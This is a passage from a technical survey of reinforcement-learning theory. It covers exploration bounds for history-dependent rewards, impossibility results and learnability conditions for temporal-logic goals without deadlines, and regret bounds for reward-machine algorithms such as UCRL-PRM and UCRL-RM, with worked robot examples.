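The fixed list saves a factor of S. With few rewards, the agent needs accurate estimates of only a few averages over next states, whereas handling every reward requires accurate estimates of all S probabilities in a row of the transition matrix. The number of possible rewards has no further effect. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, found the same for a much broader family of environments with Markovian rewards, where their reward-free bound grows with the number of candidate transition models but not with the number of candidate rewards. For a finite MDP with total reward at most 1, the bound is $S^3A^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which they acknowledge is not the best possible.

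To compare the last two rows of the table, suppose each step can earn up to 1, as Ridel and Cohen do. Then G can be as large as H, and Lin and Zhang's bound becomes $S^5A^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Markovian rewards are a special case of history-dependent rewards, so the lower bound of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ also applies to history-dependent rewards. Lin and Zhang's bound is larger by a factor of $S^3A^2H^2$, or about $2\times10^{11}$ for the robot with 100-step episodes.

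Lin and Zhang explain the increase by the fact that they must control the error of every single transition probability, while the Markovian analysis can work with errors in the value of the next state. That accounts for some of it. But much of the gap may be slack in the exploration procedure, and an observation by Ridel and Cohen suggests how much. Among all visiting frequencies that a policy can produce, consider those that maximise the sum of $\log\mu_h(s,a)$ over all states, actions and steps, and call them $\mu^*$. At the maximum, no other policy can improve the sum to first order, which means that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

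$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu^*_h(s,a)}\le SAH.$$

So a single exploration policy covers everything that any other policy might do. After n visits to a pair, the total error in its row of transition probabilities is about $\sqrt{S/n}$. If the agent follows the exploration policy for N episodes, then n is about $N\mu^*_h(s,a)$. Inserting this in Lin and Zhang's lemma and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

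$$\left|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\;\lesssim\;G\sum_{s,a,h}\mu^\pi_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{S}{N\mu^*_h(s,a)}}\;\le\;G\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^2}{N}},$$

so about $S^2AH^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes would be enough. This is a sketch and not a theorem, because it leaves out the cost of finding the exploration policy and the treatment of states that are hard to reach. Still, its dependence on S and A is the same as for Markovian rewards, and with $G=H$ it exceeds Ridel and Cohen's optimal rate by a single factor of H. If the sketch holds up, preparing for every history-dependent reward takes little more exploration than preparing for every Markovian one.

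## Impossibility proofs for goals with no deadline, and the assumptions that lift them

Lin and Zhang's exploration bound grows with the square of the episode length H, so it gives no guarantee for tasks without a fixed episode length. Many goals define such tasks, such as "get to the charging station eventually", which sets no deadline, and "never enter the stairwell", which applies for as long as the robot runs. For these goals, no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee that holds in every environment, even if the environment has only three states and the agent knows the exact goal. A guarantee becomes possible if the designer supplies one more fact about the environment or changes the goal.

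### Linear temporal logic and three of its classes

The coffee-and-mail formula belonged to a version of linear temporal logic (LTL) for finite sequences. The original LTL describes infinite ones. Its formulas combine basic propositions, such as "at the office", using "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

- $X a$: a holds at the next step.
- $F a$: a holds eventually.
- $G a$: a always holds.
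- $a\,U\,b$: a holds until b does, and b does hold at some point.

The operators can be nested. $GF a$ means that $a$ happens infinitely often, and $FG a$ means that $a$ holds forever from some point on, as when a pendulum has to swing up and then stay up. The agent tries to maximise the probability that its infinite sequence of states satisfies the formula. In effect, it receives a single reward of 1 or 0 for the whole infinite history.

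Learning depends on when an observer could tell whether the formula is true. A *finitary* formula can always be decided in a fixed number of steps. For example, $a \wedge X a$ ("a holds now and at the next step") takes two steps to check. *Guarantee* formulas, such as $F a$, state that something eventually happens. If $F a$ is true, the observer eventually finds out, but if it is false, the observer can never be sure. *Safety* formulas, such as $G a$, state that something always holds. A violation of $G a$ shows up at a definite step, but the observer can never confirm that $G a$ is true. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas, while $GF a$ is neither. The robot's errand is a guarantee formula on infinite sequences, and adding "within 100 steps" makes it finitary.

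### Two mirror-image environments

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if it is finitary. PAC-learnability here requires the number of samples to be polynomial in S, A, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and to depend on nothing else.

Finitary formulas are learnable because the product process turns them into ordinary tasks of fixed length, although the automaton's size may be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

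The proof that nothing else is learnable uses two environments, each of which can be pictured as a room with two levers. Most pulls do nothing, but with probability p the good lever sends the agent to a charging station and the bad lever, with the same probability, drops it into a pit. The agent stays in either place forever. The good lever is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. The goal is $F\,\text{charger}$, and the agent may reset to the room at any time.

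1. Any policy that the agent settles on will get it out of the room sooner or later. The pull that does so leads to the charger in one environment and to the pit in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The best achievable probability is 1 in both. For $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$, no policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in both.

2. Until some pull has moved the agent, its data look the same in both environments. In at least one of them, its chance of picking a good policy from such data is at most $1/2$.

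3. The probability that N pulls all do nothing is $(1-p)^N$. In one of the environments, the agent therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs
$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

At $p=0.001$, it takes 2,995 pulls to see a lever work with 95% probability. (The lower bound for $\delta=0.05$ is 2,302, because an agent that has never seen a lever work can still guess right half of the time.) At $p=0.000001$, it takes about three million pulls. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever $p$ is, so a bound that depends only on $S$, $A$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ would be the same for every $p$, and no finite number of pulls is enough for every $p>0$.

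The same pair of environments works for "never fall into the pit". To cover other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has either a satisfying sequence that later events could always spoil or a violating sequence that later events could always rescue. They arrange the labels so that waiting in the room follows this sequence, one exit continues it forever, and the other exit spoils or rescues it. The formula is then true exactly when the agent leaves by the correct exit.

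Goals with no deadline are difficult because a tiny change in a transition probability p can completely change what is achievable. Suppose the goal is "reach the charger". If p is 0, the agent never reaches it, but if p is one in a billion, an agent that keeps trying eventually reaches it with probability 1. The simulation lemma of the previous section multiplies the effect of such an error by H, which is infinite here. Memory adds little to the difficulty, since the machine for this goal needs only two states and the agent can see both.

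### How existing algorithms behave as p shrinks

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combine five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). They ran each algorithm on the two-lever environment for up to 100,000 steps, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and estimated how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of optimal.

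The main plot shows Q-learning with a reward scheme from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019). For each p, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 with more experience, but it rises later when p is smaller. The other algorithms showed a similar pattern, and so did all the algorithms on a grid with traps and sticky cells. A user who does not know p cannot tell which curve applies, so they do not know when to stop.

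Yang and colleagues describe the number of steps needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as $p$ falls, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to $1/p$. If the growth in the experiments is faster than $1/p$, the theorem does not explain the excess, and better algorithms might remove it.

### Why deadlines and discounting remove the problem

Suppose the agent has to reach the charger within 100 steps. At $p=0.001$, pulling the good lever every time succeeds with probability $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. If the allowed error is $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent can pull either lever, because even a policy that never succeeds is within 0.1 of optimal. More generally, a transition with probability below $\varepsilon/H$ changes the chance of success within $H$ steps by less than $\varepsilon$, so the agent can miss it and stay within the allowed error. A more likely transition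 appears with at least 95% probability within about $3H/\varepsilon$ tries, a number that does not depend on $p$.

Discounting has the same effect. If reaching the charger at step k is worth $0.99^k$, the best expected score at $p=0.001$ is only 0.09.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turns this into a general condition. It treats a goal as a function that scores infinite sequences. The goal is learnable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two sequences that agree on their first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This condition, called uniform continuity, is sufficient but not necessary. The proof cuts the task off at step $H$, treats each history up to that point as a state, and applies a known algorithm for fixed-length tasks.

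A discounted reward machine meets the condition. If each reward is at most 1, the rewards after step $H$ add at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, so for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 917 steps are enough. "Eventually reach the charger" does not meet it, because two sequences can agree for a million steps before one of them reaches the charger.

In this theorem, "learnable" means only that a finite number of samples is enough. That number need not be polynomial, and it is exponential in H when histories are used as states. An agent that sees the machine's state needs far fewer samples if it uses the product process.

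Replacing an LTL goal with a discounted score creates a more serious problem, because the guarantee then applies only to the discounted score. In the two-lever room with $p=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that always pulls the bad lever is within 0.1 of the best discounted score, but it eventually ends up in the pit with probability 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues try to close this gap by designing rewards and discount factors so that the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This works once the discount factors are close enough to 1. Yang and colleagues note in the earlier paper that how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

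### Discounting inside the logic

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) makes discounting part of the meaning of the formula. Each temporal operator has a discount factor $\lambda$ below 1, and a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "Eventually a" has value $\lambda^n$ if a first holds at step n. "Always a" has value $1-\lambda^n$ if a first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger.

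Events after step $T$ can change the value by at most $\lambda^T$. For $\lambda=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent can ignore everything after 459 steps. This gives a PAC algorithm that doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. But the algorithm's states include the whole sequence of labels so far, so there may be exponentially many of them.

If all operators share the same $\lambda$, Alur and colleagues can compile the formula into a reward machine. The machine for "A or B", for example, runs the machines for A and B side by side and records how far one is ahead, relative to what is still left to earn. It drops the trailing machine once that machine can no longer catch up. Alur and colleagues prove that only finitely many leads can occur, so the combined machine is finite, and the agent can run any algorithm for discounted rewards on the product of this machine and the environment.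 This can fail when operators have different values of $\lambda$, as they show with a formula for which the best policy needs unlimited memory.

Discounting changes what formulas mean. "Always a, and eventually not a" is a contradiction in LTL, but in the discounted version with $\lambda=0.99$, an agent scores almost 0.5 by keeping a true for 69 steps and then breaking it. A robot that must never enter the stairwell, but does so at step 500, still scores 0.993. Discounting may be acceptable if the designer wants things done soon or failures delayed, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that the robot must never break.

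Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a related logic in which each operator expires at a random time. Yang and colleagues' continuity condition covers it too.

### The ε-recurrence time

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) keep the goal unchanged and add a parameter for how long the environment's long-run behaviour takes to become apparent.

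They work in the product of the environment and an automaton for the formula. This automaton reads infinite sequences and accepts or rejects each one according to which of its states recur forever. Once the agent fixes a policy that depends only on the current product state, the product becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. Such a chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. Whether the formula is true depends only on which group the chain enters.

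The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time of a chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of T steps visits every state of some such group twice. For the whole environment, T is the largest value over all policies of this kind. In the two-lever room with $p=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, T is about 3,000 steps, and the agent spends nearly all of them waiting for a lever to work. T grows as p shrinks, so an agent that knows T also knows that p is not arbitrarily small. The impossibility proof depends on the agent not knowing this.

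Their algorithm, ω-PAC, adapts R-Max. Its inputs are S, A, T, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, from which it computes a threshold k.

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state in which the goal counts as achieved forever.

2. Compute the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the goal in this model.

3. Follow it for T steps from the start state and record the transitions. When a pair has k visits, mark it as known and replace the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies.

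4. Repeat from the second step. Stop when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps, and return that policy.

The threshold is
$$k=\left\lceil\frac{S^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$
which makes each estimated transition probability accurate to within $\varepsilon/(ST)$. Summed over S possible next states and T steps, these errors total at most $\varepsilon$. Cutting runs off at T steps adds at most $2\varepsilon$, because a run may not have settled by then. The model's prediction for any policy of the relevant kind is therefore within $3\varepsilon$ of its true value. This error applies to both the returned policy and the optimal one, so the policy that is best in the model is within $6\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$.

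Optimism limits how long this takes. If the current policy is much worse than optimal, its value in the model must come from successes the model assumes at unknown pairs, so the policy has a good chance of reaching one of those pairs within T steps. That can happen at most $kSA$ times before every pair is known. Perez and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the current policy is more than $9\varepsilon$ below optimal on at most about
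$$\frac{S^3AT^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$
steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of product states, so an automaton with Q states multiplies the bound by $Q^3$ if T stays the same.

In one experiment, an agent had to visit two cells of a small grid infinitely often without getting stuck in a trap. Each action specified a diagonal, and the agent moved in either of that diagonal's two component directions with probability 0.4 each, or otherwise stayed put. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, and Perez and colleagues set $\varepsilon=1/20$ and $\delta=1/10$. ω-PAC took about 40 minutes and returned an optimal policy in every run they observed. The formula for k gives about 71 million visits per state-action pair in this case, and the theoretical guarantee is only for a policy within 0.3 of optimal. In a second experiment, on a chain of states with 20 runs for each of several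 thresholds, much smaller values of k were typically enough.

It is less clear whether anyone would know T in practice. If every action has a fixed outcome, as on the robot's grid, T is at most twice the number of product states, because a policy must start repeating itself once it runs out of new states. With random outcomes, T depends on the slowest policy in the environment, including policies nobody would want to use.

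### Other facts that a designer could supply

**The smallest transition probability.** Suppose the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below $p_{\min}=0.001$. If an action has not led out of a group of states in 2,995 tries, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that the action cannot lead out. Perez and colleagues credit a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues with PAC guarantees of this kind for reaching a target. They also show that $p_{\min}$ gives an upper limit on the recurrence time. The limit is very loose because it allows for an environment in which the agent has to make S unlikely moves in a row. For the two-lever room, it is 22 billion steps instead of 3,000.

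**The transition graph.** The designer may know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This solves the problem in the two-lever room, because the graph shows which lever can lead to the charger, but it is not enough in general. In a modified room, each lever can lead to both places. When the good lever works, it leads to the charger nine times out of ten, and when the bad lever works, it leads to the pit just as often. Both environments now have the same graph, and the agent again has to wait for a transition of unknown probability. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm uses the graph, but Yang and colleagues point out that its guarantee also depends on a time horizon.

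A **generative model** is a simulator that lets the agent sample any action in any state without travelling there. It reduces the need for exploration but does not lift the impossibility, because Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers learners that have one. In the two-lever room, the agent can already pull either lever any number of times, so a simulator would not help. A 2022 algorithm by Voloshin and colleagues relies on a generative model but also assumes a known $p_{\min}$.

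**The time a good policy needs.** In 2024, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee proposed the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that reach it. If this is at most L, Markov's inequality implies that few successful runs take much longer than L. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which extends the idea to two-player games, shows that a cut-off at $2(L+1)/\varepsilon$ steps changes the probability of success by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The cut-off turns the problem into an ordinary task with a deadline. In the two-lever room, L is 1,000, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the deadline is 20,020 steps. L seems easier to estimate than T, because a designer often has some idea of how long a competent agent would take.

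### Regret for temporal-logic goals

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives the first regret bound for general LTL goals. It defines a policy's value as the probability that the policy satisfies the formula.

UCRL2 does not apply here because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. The product usually lacks this property even if the environment has it. For example, once the robot has broken a "never" rule, no sequence of moves can undo it. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the agent can reset and that $p_{\min}$ is known.

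1. Use $p_{\min}$ to learn which transitions are possible. Together with the automaton, this shows which groups of product states satisfy the goal if the agent stays in them forever. The task is then to reach one of these good groups and avoid the bad ones.

2. Before each episode, compute the best policy for the most favourable model that the data allow, as UCRL2 does.

3. Follow this policy until the agent reaches a good group or a deadline passes. If it enters a bad group, return it to the start and carry on. The deadline is long enough that, in the favourable model, the agent would rarely miss it, and it gets longer in later episodes.

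The proof counts each missed deadline as a complete failure and shows that the number of missed deadlines grows only as $\sqrt K$. The usual optimism argument bounds the regret from the remaining episodes, so total regret is of order $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors.

The constant in front of $\sqrt K$ can be enormous because it contains the square root of the longest deadline, which the proof bounds only by a multiple of $1/p_{\min}^{S}$. For the two-lever room with $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is larger than $K$, and therefore vacuous, until the agent has run more than $10^{17}$ episodes. In practice the algorithm does far better than the bound guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues report that it converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC in a gridworld.

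### Learning without any extra facts

If the designer knows none of these parameters, the agent can still guess them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) studies goals of the form "eventually reach a target". Other LTL goals reduce to this form once the agent knows the transition graph. In stage $k$, the paper's algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is $1/2^k$ and aims for a policy within $1/2^k$ of optimal, with a failure probability of at most $1/2^k$.

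In the two-lever room with $p=0.001$, the assumption is wrong for the first nine stages and correct from the tenth, where the guess is $1/1024$. From then on, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. An environment has finitely many policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a gap between the best value among them and the next best. Once the allowed error is smaller than this gap, any nearly optimal policy of this kind is optimal. The failure probabilities of the later stages have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

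This is stronger than an earlier convergence result by Le and colleagues, in which the policies only approach optimality. It is also stronger in the long run than a $\sqrt K$ regret bound, which allows the agent to keep returning to suboptimal policies forever, as long as it does so less and less often. It does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent never learns that it has passed the decisive stage. The stages can be very long, since the number of simulated runs the proof requires may grow exponentially with the number of states.

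Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm with practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. Policy quality typically stopped changing at stage 2. On a version of the dining philosophers problem, the policy was also stable from stage 2, but the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the probability of success only began to converge around stage 16, so the agent was acting optimally long before it had the data to confirm it.

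## Regret proofs for continuing tasks when the machine's state is visible

A goal like "eventually reach the charger" is hard to learn because one rare transition can decide whether the agent succeeds. Many continuing tasks instead give rewards repeatedly, as when a robot patrols a building or delivers coffee all day. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes and sees the machine's state, some algorithms have regret that grows only as $\sqrt T$. Researchers have not yet settled how much the number of machine states Q adds to that regret.

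Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, proved what they believe are the first regret bounds for this setting. Their machines are deterministic and the agent knows them in advance. In the 2024 paper, with Ma as an additional author, Bourel and colleagues extended the results to probabilistic machines whose rules the agent has to learn. (Lin and Zhang also bound regret for probabilistic machines, but in the episodic setting and for an agent that knows the machine's probabilities.)

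### A washing machine that needs an access card

The 2024 paper uses a laundry task as its example. A robot has to collect a basket of dirty clothes from the upper hall and an access card, in either order, and take them to a washing machine in the lower hall. It receives a reward once it has washed the clothes and returned the basket and card, and a penalty if it runs the machine without clothes. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and to each side with probability 0.15.

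The washing machine is unreliable too. It starts with probability 0.95 if the robot has the card and 0.01 otherwise. The same event, "robot tries to start the washing machine", can therefore lead to different states of the reward machine. A probabilistic reward machine models this by replacing the fixed transition rule with probabilities $\tau(q'|q,\sigma)$, where q is the current reward machine state, $\sigma$ the label and q' the next state. The reward may also be random, with a distribution that depends only on q and $\sigma$.

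The product process is still an ordinary MDP. In the earlier proof, the machine contributed a factor of 1 or 0, and $\tau$ now takes its place:

$$\Pr(s',q'\mid s,q,a)=p(s'|s,a)\cdot\tau(q'|q,L(s,a)).$$

At every step, the agent sees the environment state, the machine state and the label, but it does not know p or $\tau$. Bourel and colleagues assume that the agent knows the average rewards, but show that learning them adds only a term that does not depend on any diameter.

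They also assume that the agent can get from any pair of environment state and machine state to any other. This excludes machines with a final state, such as DONE in the coffee-and-mail errand. The errand meets the assumption if it repeats, so that each delivery returns the machine to NOTHING, leaving four machine states.

The diameter of the product process, $D^\times$, measures trips between pairs of environment and machine states instead of between environment states. It can be far larger than the diameter of the environment. In an example from the 2023 paper, the environment has two states, and the machine reaches its last state only after an event of probability $p$ occurs $L$ times in a row. Other events undo its progress. For $p=0.1$ and $L=5$, the environment's diameter is about 1.1 steps, but $D^\times$ is more than 100,000.

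### The cost of ignoring the structure

Run on the product, UCRL2 keeps the guarantee of Jaksch and colleagues with SQ in place of S, which gives, up to logarithms,

$$D^\times\, S\,Q\,\sqrt{AT}.$$

The factor Q comes from learning the environment's transitions anew for every machine state.

Another existing approach is to ignore the machine and treat the task as an MDP whose rewards occasionally change. Jaksch and colleagues prove that a version of UCRL2 that restarts at longer and longer intervals has regret of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt A$ if the MDP changes fewer than $\ell$ times. But a reward machine may change state every few dozen steps throughout the task. Then $\ell$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound does too, and it no longer guarantees that the agent learns anything.

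### UCRL-PRM, step by step

The algorithm in the 2024 paper, UCRL-PRM, follows UCRL2 but uses the fact that each transition probability in the product has two factors.

1. **Count separately.** For each environment state and action, the agent counts visits $N(s,a)$ whatever the machine state. For each machine state and label, it counts visits $N(q,\sigma)$ wherever in the environment they happen. All the robot's moves in the hall then go into one estimate, and so do all its attempts to start the washing machine with card and clothes.

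2. **Build two confidence sets.** One contains the plausible environment transitions p and the other the plausible machine transitions $\tau$. The variant UCRL-PRM-L1 limits the total error in each row of probabilities, which is at most about $\sqrt{S/N(s,a)}$ for the environment and $\sqrt{Q/N(q,\sigma)}$ for the machine. UCRL-PRM-B gives each single probability its own interval, based on Bernstein's inequality, which is narrow for probabilities close to 0 or 1. With high probability, the sets contain the true values at all times.

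3. **Enlarge the set of models.** An optimistic agent would like to plan in the best model that combines a plausible p with a plausible $\tau$. Finding it is hard because the two multiply each other, for reasons explained below. UCRL-PRM therefore searches a larger set that is easier to handle.

4. **Plan with extended value iteration.** The agent starts with value 0 for every pair and repeatedly computes
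$$u_{\text{new}}(q,s)=\max_a\Big[\bar\nu(q,L(s,a))+\max_{P}\sum_{q',s'}P(q',s')\,u(q',s')\Big],$$
where $\bar\nu$ is the average reward and P ranges over the plausible distributions of the next pair. It stops when all values grow by nearly the same amount per round. That amount is the average reward per step that the optimistic model promises. If planning begins at step t, the resulting policy is within $1/\sqrt t$ of the best in the enlarged set.

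5. **Keep the policy until some count doubles.** The agent plans again when the visits to some pair $(s,a)$ or $(q,\sigma)$ have doubled since the last plan.

Under the doubling rule, the agent plans at most $SA\log_2(8T/SA)+QE\log_2(8T/QE)$ times in T steps, where E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. For the repeating coffee errand, with $S=108$, $A=4$, $Q=4$ and $E=2$, the limit is about 6,300 plans in a million steps, compared with about 21,000 for UCRL2 on the product.

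The difficulty in the third step shows up even in a tiny case. Suppose the next environment state is A or B, and the next machine state is 1 or 2. The pair (A,1) has value 1, (B,2) has value 0.9, and the other two pairs have value 0. Let x be the probability of A and y the probability of 1, and suppose the data allow both to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent wants to maximise

$$xy+0.9\,(1-x)(1-y).$$

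This is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x, but not linear in both together. It has one peak at $x=y=0.6$, with value 0.504, and a lower one at $x=y=0.4$, with value 0.484. A method that adjusts one variable at a time can get stuck on the lower peak. Bourel and colleagues point out that such problems, called bilinear programs, are NP-hard in general.

Their enlarged set, which they call a surrogate set, drops the requirement that P be a product. In UCRL-PRM-L1, it contains every distribution over pairs whose total distance from the estimated product $\hat p\,\hat\tau$ is at most the sum of the two error limits. It includes every model that the original sets allow, because the error of a product of two distributions is never more than the sum of their errors. The enlarged set therefore still contains the true model, and the agent stays optimistic.

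The agent can now find the best P easily by sorting the pairs by value, adding probability to the best one, and taking the same amount away from the worst. In the example, the estimates are $x=y=0.5$ and each pair has probability 0.25. The allowed error is 0.2 for each factor, or 0.4 in total, so the agent can move 0.2 from a worthless pair to (A,1). This gives a value of 0.675, well above the 0.504 achievable under the original sets. The surrogate makes the agent more optimistic than the data warrant, so it explores somewhat more, but this affects only the constant in the regret bound.

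### What the bounds contain

The proof bounds the regret of each step using the uncertainty at the pair the agent visits. If the estimated transition probabilities at a pair are off by a small amount, the loss is at most about that amount times the spread of the values u. The spread is at most $D^\times$ because the agent could travel from the worst pair to the best one in $D^\times$ steps on average, missing a reward of at most 1 at each step.

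Every step adds one visit to an environment counter and at most one to a machine counter. Summing the errors from the second step of the algorithm over all visits, as in the standard optimism proof, gives a total of order

$$\sqrt S\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{N(s,a)}+\sqrt Q\sum_{q,\sigma}\sqrt{N(q,\sigma)}\;\le\;\sqrt{S\cdot SAT}+\sqrt{Q\cdot\textstyle\sum_q E_q\,T},$$

where $E_q$ is the number of labels that matter in machine state q. The regret of UCRL-PRM-L1 is therefore, up to logarithms,

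$$D^\times\Big(S\sqrt A+\sqrt{Q\textstyle\sum_q E_q}\Big)\sqrt T.$$

Under the roots, SA and $\sum_q E_q$ are the numbers of rows of probabilities to learn for the environment and the machine, respectively. The additional S and Q are there because each row contains many probabilities. The terms containing S and Q are added in this bound, while the UCRL2 bound multiplies S and Q together.

(The exact bound has $S+\log(T/\delta)$ in place of the additional S, and Bourel and colleagues also discuss the case where the logarithm is larger. On a map of 108 cells, that case begins at around $10^{47}$ steps.)

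UCRL-PRM-B does better when each action has few possible outcomes. Let $\Gamma_{s,a}$ be the number of environment states that can follow s and a, and $\Gamma_{q,\sigma}$ the number of machine states that can follow q and $\sigma$. The leading term becomes

$$D^\times\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s,a}\Gamma_{s,a}}+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{q,\sigma}\Gamma_{q,\sigma}}\Big)\sqrt T.$$

It is the counterpart of UCRL2B, a version of UCRL2 with the same kind of intervals. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) analyses UCRL2B for ordinary MDPs.

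To compare the bounds, suppose the coffee robot repeats its errand forever, the coffee machine occasionally fails, and the robot's moves slip like the laundry robot's, so that each move has at most three possible outcomes. The table shows the factor that multiplies $D^\times\sqrt T$ in each bound, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Factor | Coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 on the product | $SQ\sqrt A$ | 864 |
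| UCRL-PRM-L1 | $S\sqrt A+\sqrt{Q\sum_q E_q}$ | 220 |
| UCRL2B on the product | $\sqrt{\sum_{q,s,a}\Gamma_{q,s,a}}$ | 72 |
| UCRL-PRM-B | $\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\Gamma_{s,a}}+\sqrt{\sum_{q,\sigma}\Gamma_{q,\sigma}}$ | 39 |

Learning the machine's rules contributes only 4.5 of the 220, so almost all of it comes from learning how the robot moves. The 39 for UCRL-PRM-B is a little misleading because its bound has another term, of order $D^\times Q^2S^2AE$, that hardly grows with T. For this robot, $Q^2S^2AE$ is about 1.5 million. If we ignore logarithms, UCRL-PRM-L1 has the smaller bound until about 70 million steps.

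### Deterministic machines and the RM-restricted diameter

If the machine is deterministic and the agent knows the machine, the second counter is unnecessary. The algorithm then has only one set of probabilities to choose, so the bilinear problem disappears as well. The result is UCRL-RM, the 2023 paper's algorithm, which again has an L1 and a B variant.

The proof can then also replace $D^\times$ with a smaller quantity. When the robot is in environment state $s$ and the machine is in state $q$, the machine can only move next to the few states that some label available in $s$ leads to from $q$. Let $B_{q,s}$ be the set of these states. An error in the robot's estimated transition probabilities can only shift probability among pairs whose machine state is in $B_{q,s}$, so the proof only needs to bound the spread of values among those pairs.

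Bourel and colleagues define the RM-restricted diameter $D_{q,s}$ as the average number of steps between the two hardest-to-connect pairs of a machine state in $B_{q,s}$ and any environment state. The trip may pass through machine states outside $B_{q,s}$. $D_{q,s}$ is at most $D^\times$. It is at least the diameter of the environment, because the pairs still include every environment state.

With $c_M=\sum_s\max_q D_{q,s}^2$, the regret of UCRL-RM-L1 is at most of order

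$$\sqrt{c_M\,A\,T\,(S+\log(T/\delta))}\;+\;D^\times\sqrt{T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

To compute $c_M$, take the largest restricted diameter over machine states for each environment state, square it, and sum over environment states. If every restricted diameter equals $D^\times$, then $c_M=S(D^\times)^2$ and the leading term is $D^\times S\sqrt{AT}$, a factor of $Q$ smaller than the UCRL2 bound. For UCRL-RM-B, $\sum_{s,a}\Gamma_{s,a}\max_q D_{q,s}^2$ replaces $c_MA(S+\log(T/\delta))$, up to a very slowly growing logarithm.

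The 2024 paper leaves open whether probabilistic machines allow a similar refinement. One obstacle seems to be UCRL-PRM-L1's surrogate set, which lets the planner shift probability to any pair in the product, including pairs with machine states that no current label leads to.

### A ring of 20 machine states

An example from both papers shows how far the two diameters can differ. The environment has two states, $o_0$ and $o_1$. At each step, the agent moves to the other state with probability p and otherwise stays. The machine's Q states form a ring. In $o_0$ the agent has one action, which does not affect the machine. In $o_1$ it has two actions, which produce events that move the machine one state clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring.

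The farthest machine states are $\lfloor Q/2\rfloor$ places apart. Bourel and colleagues calculate

$$D^\times=\frac{\lfloor Q/2\rfloor}{p}+1+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad D_{q,o_1}=\frac{2}{p}+1+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad D_{q,o_0}=\frac1p.$$

The middle formula contains a 2 because the ring can turn either way from q, and q's two neighbours are two places apart. With $Q=20$ and $p=0.1$, the diameter of the product, $D^\times$, is about 101 steps, and the restricted diameters are about 21 and 10. If Q doubles, $D^\times$ roughly doubles, while the restricted diameters stay the same.

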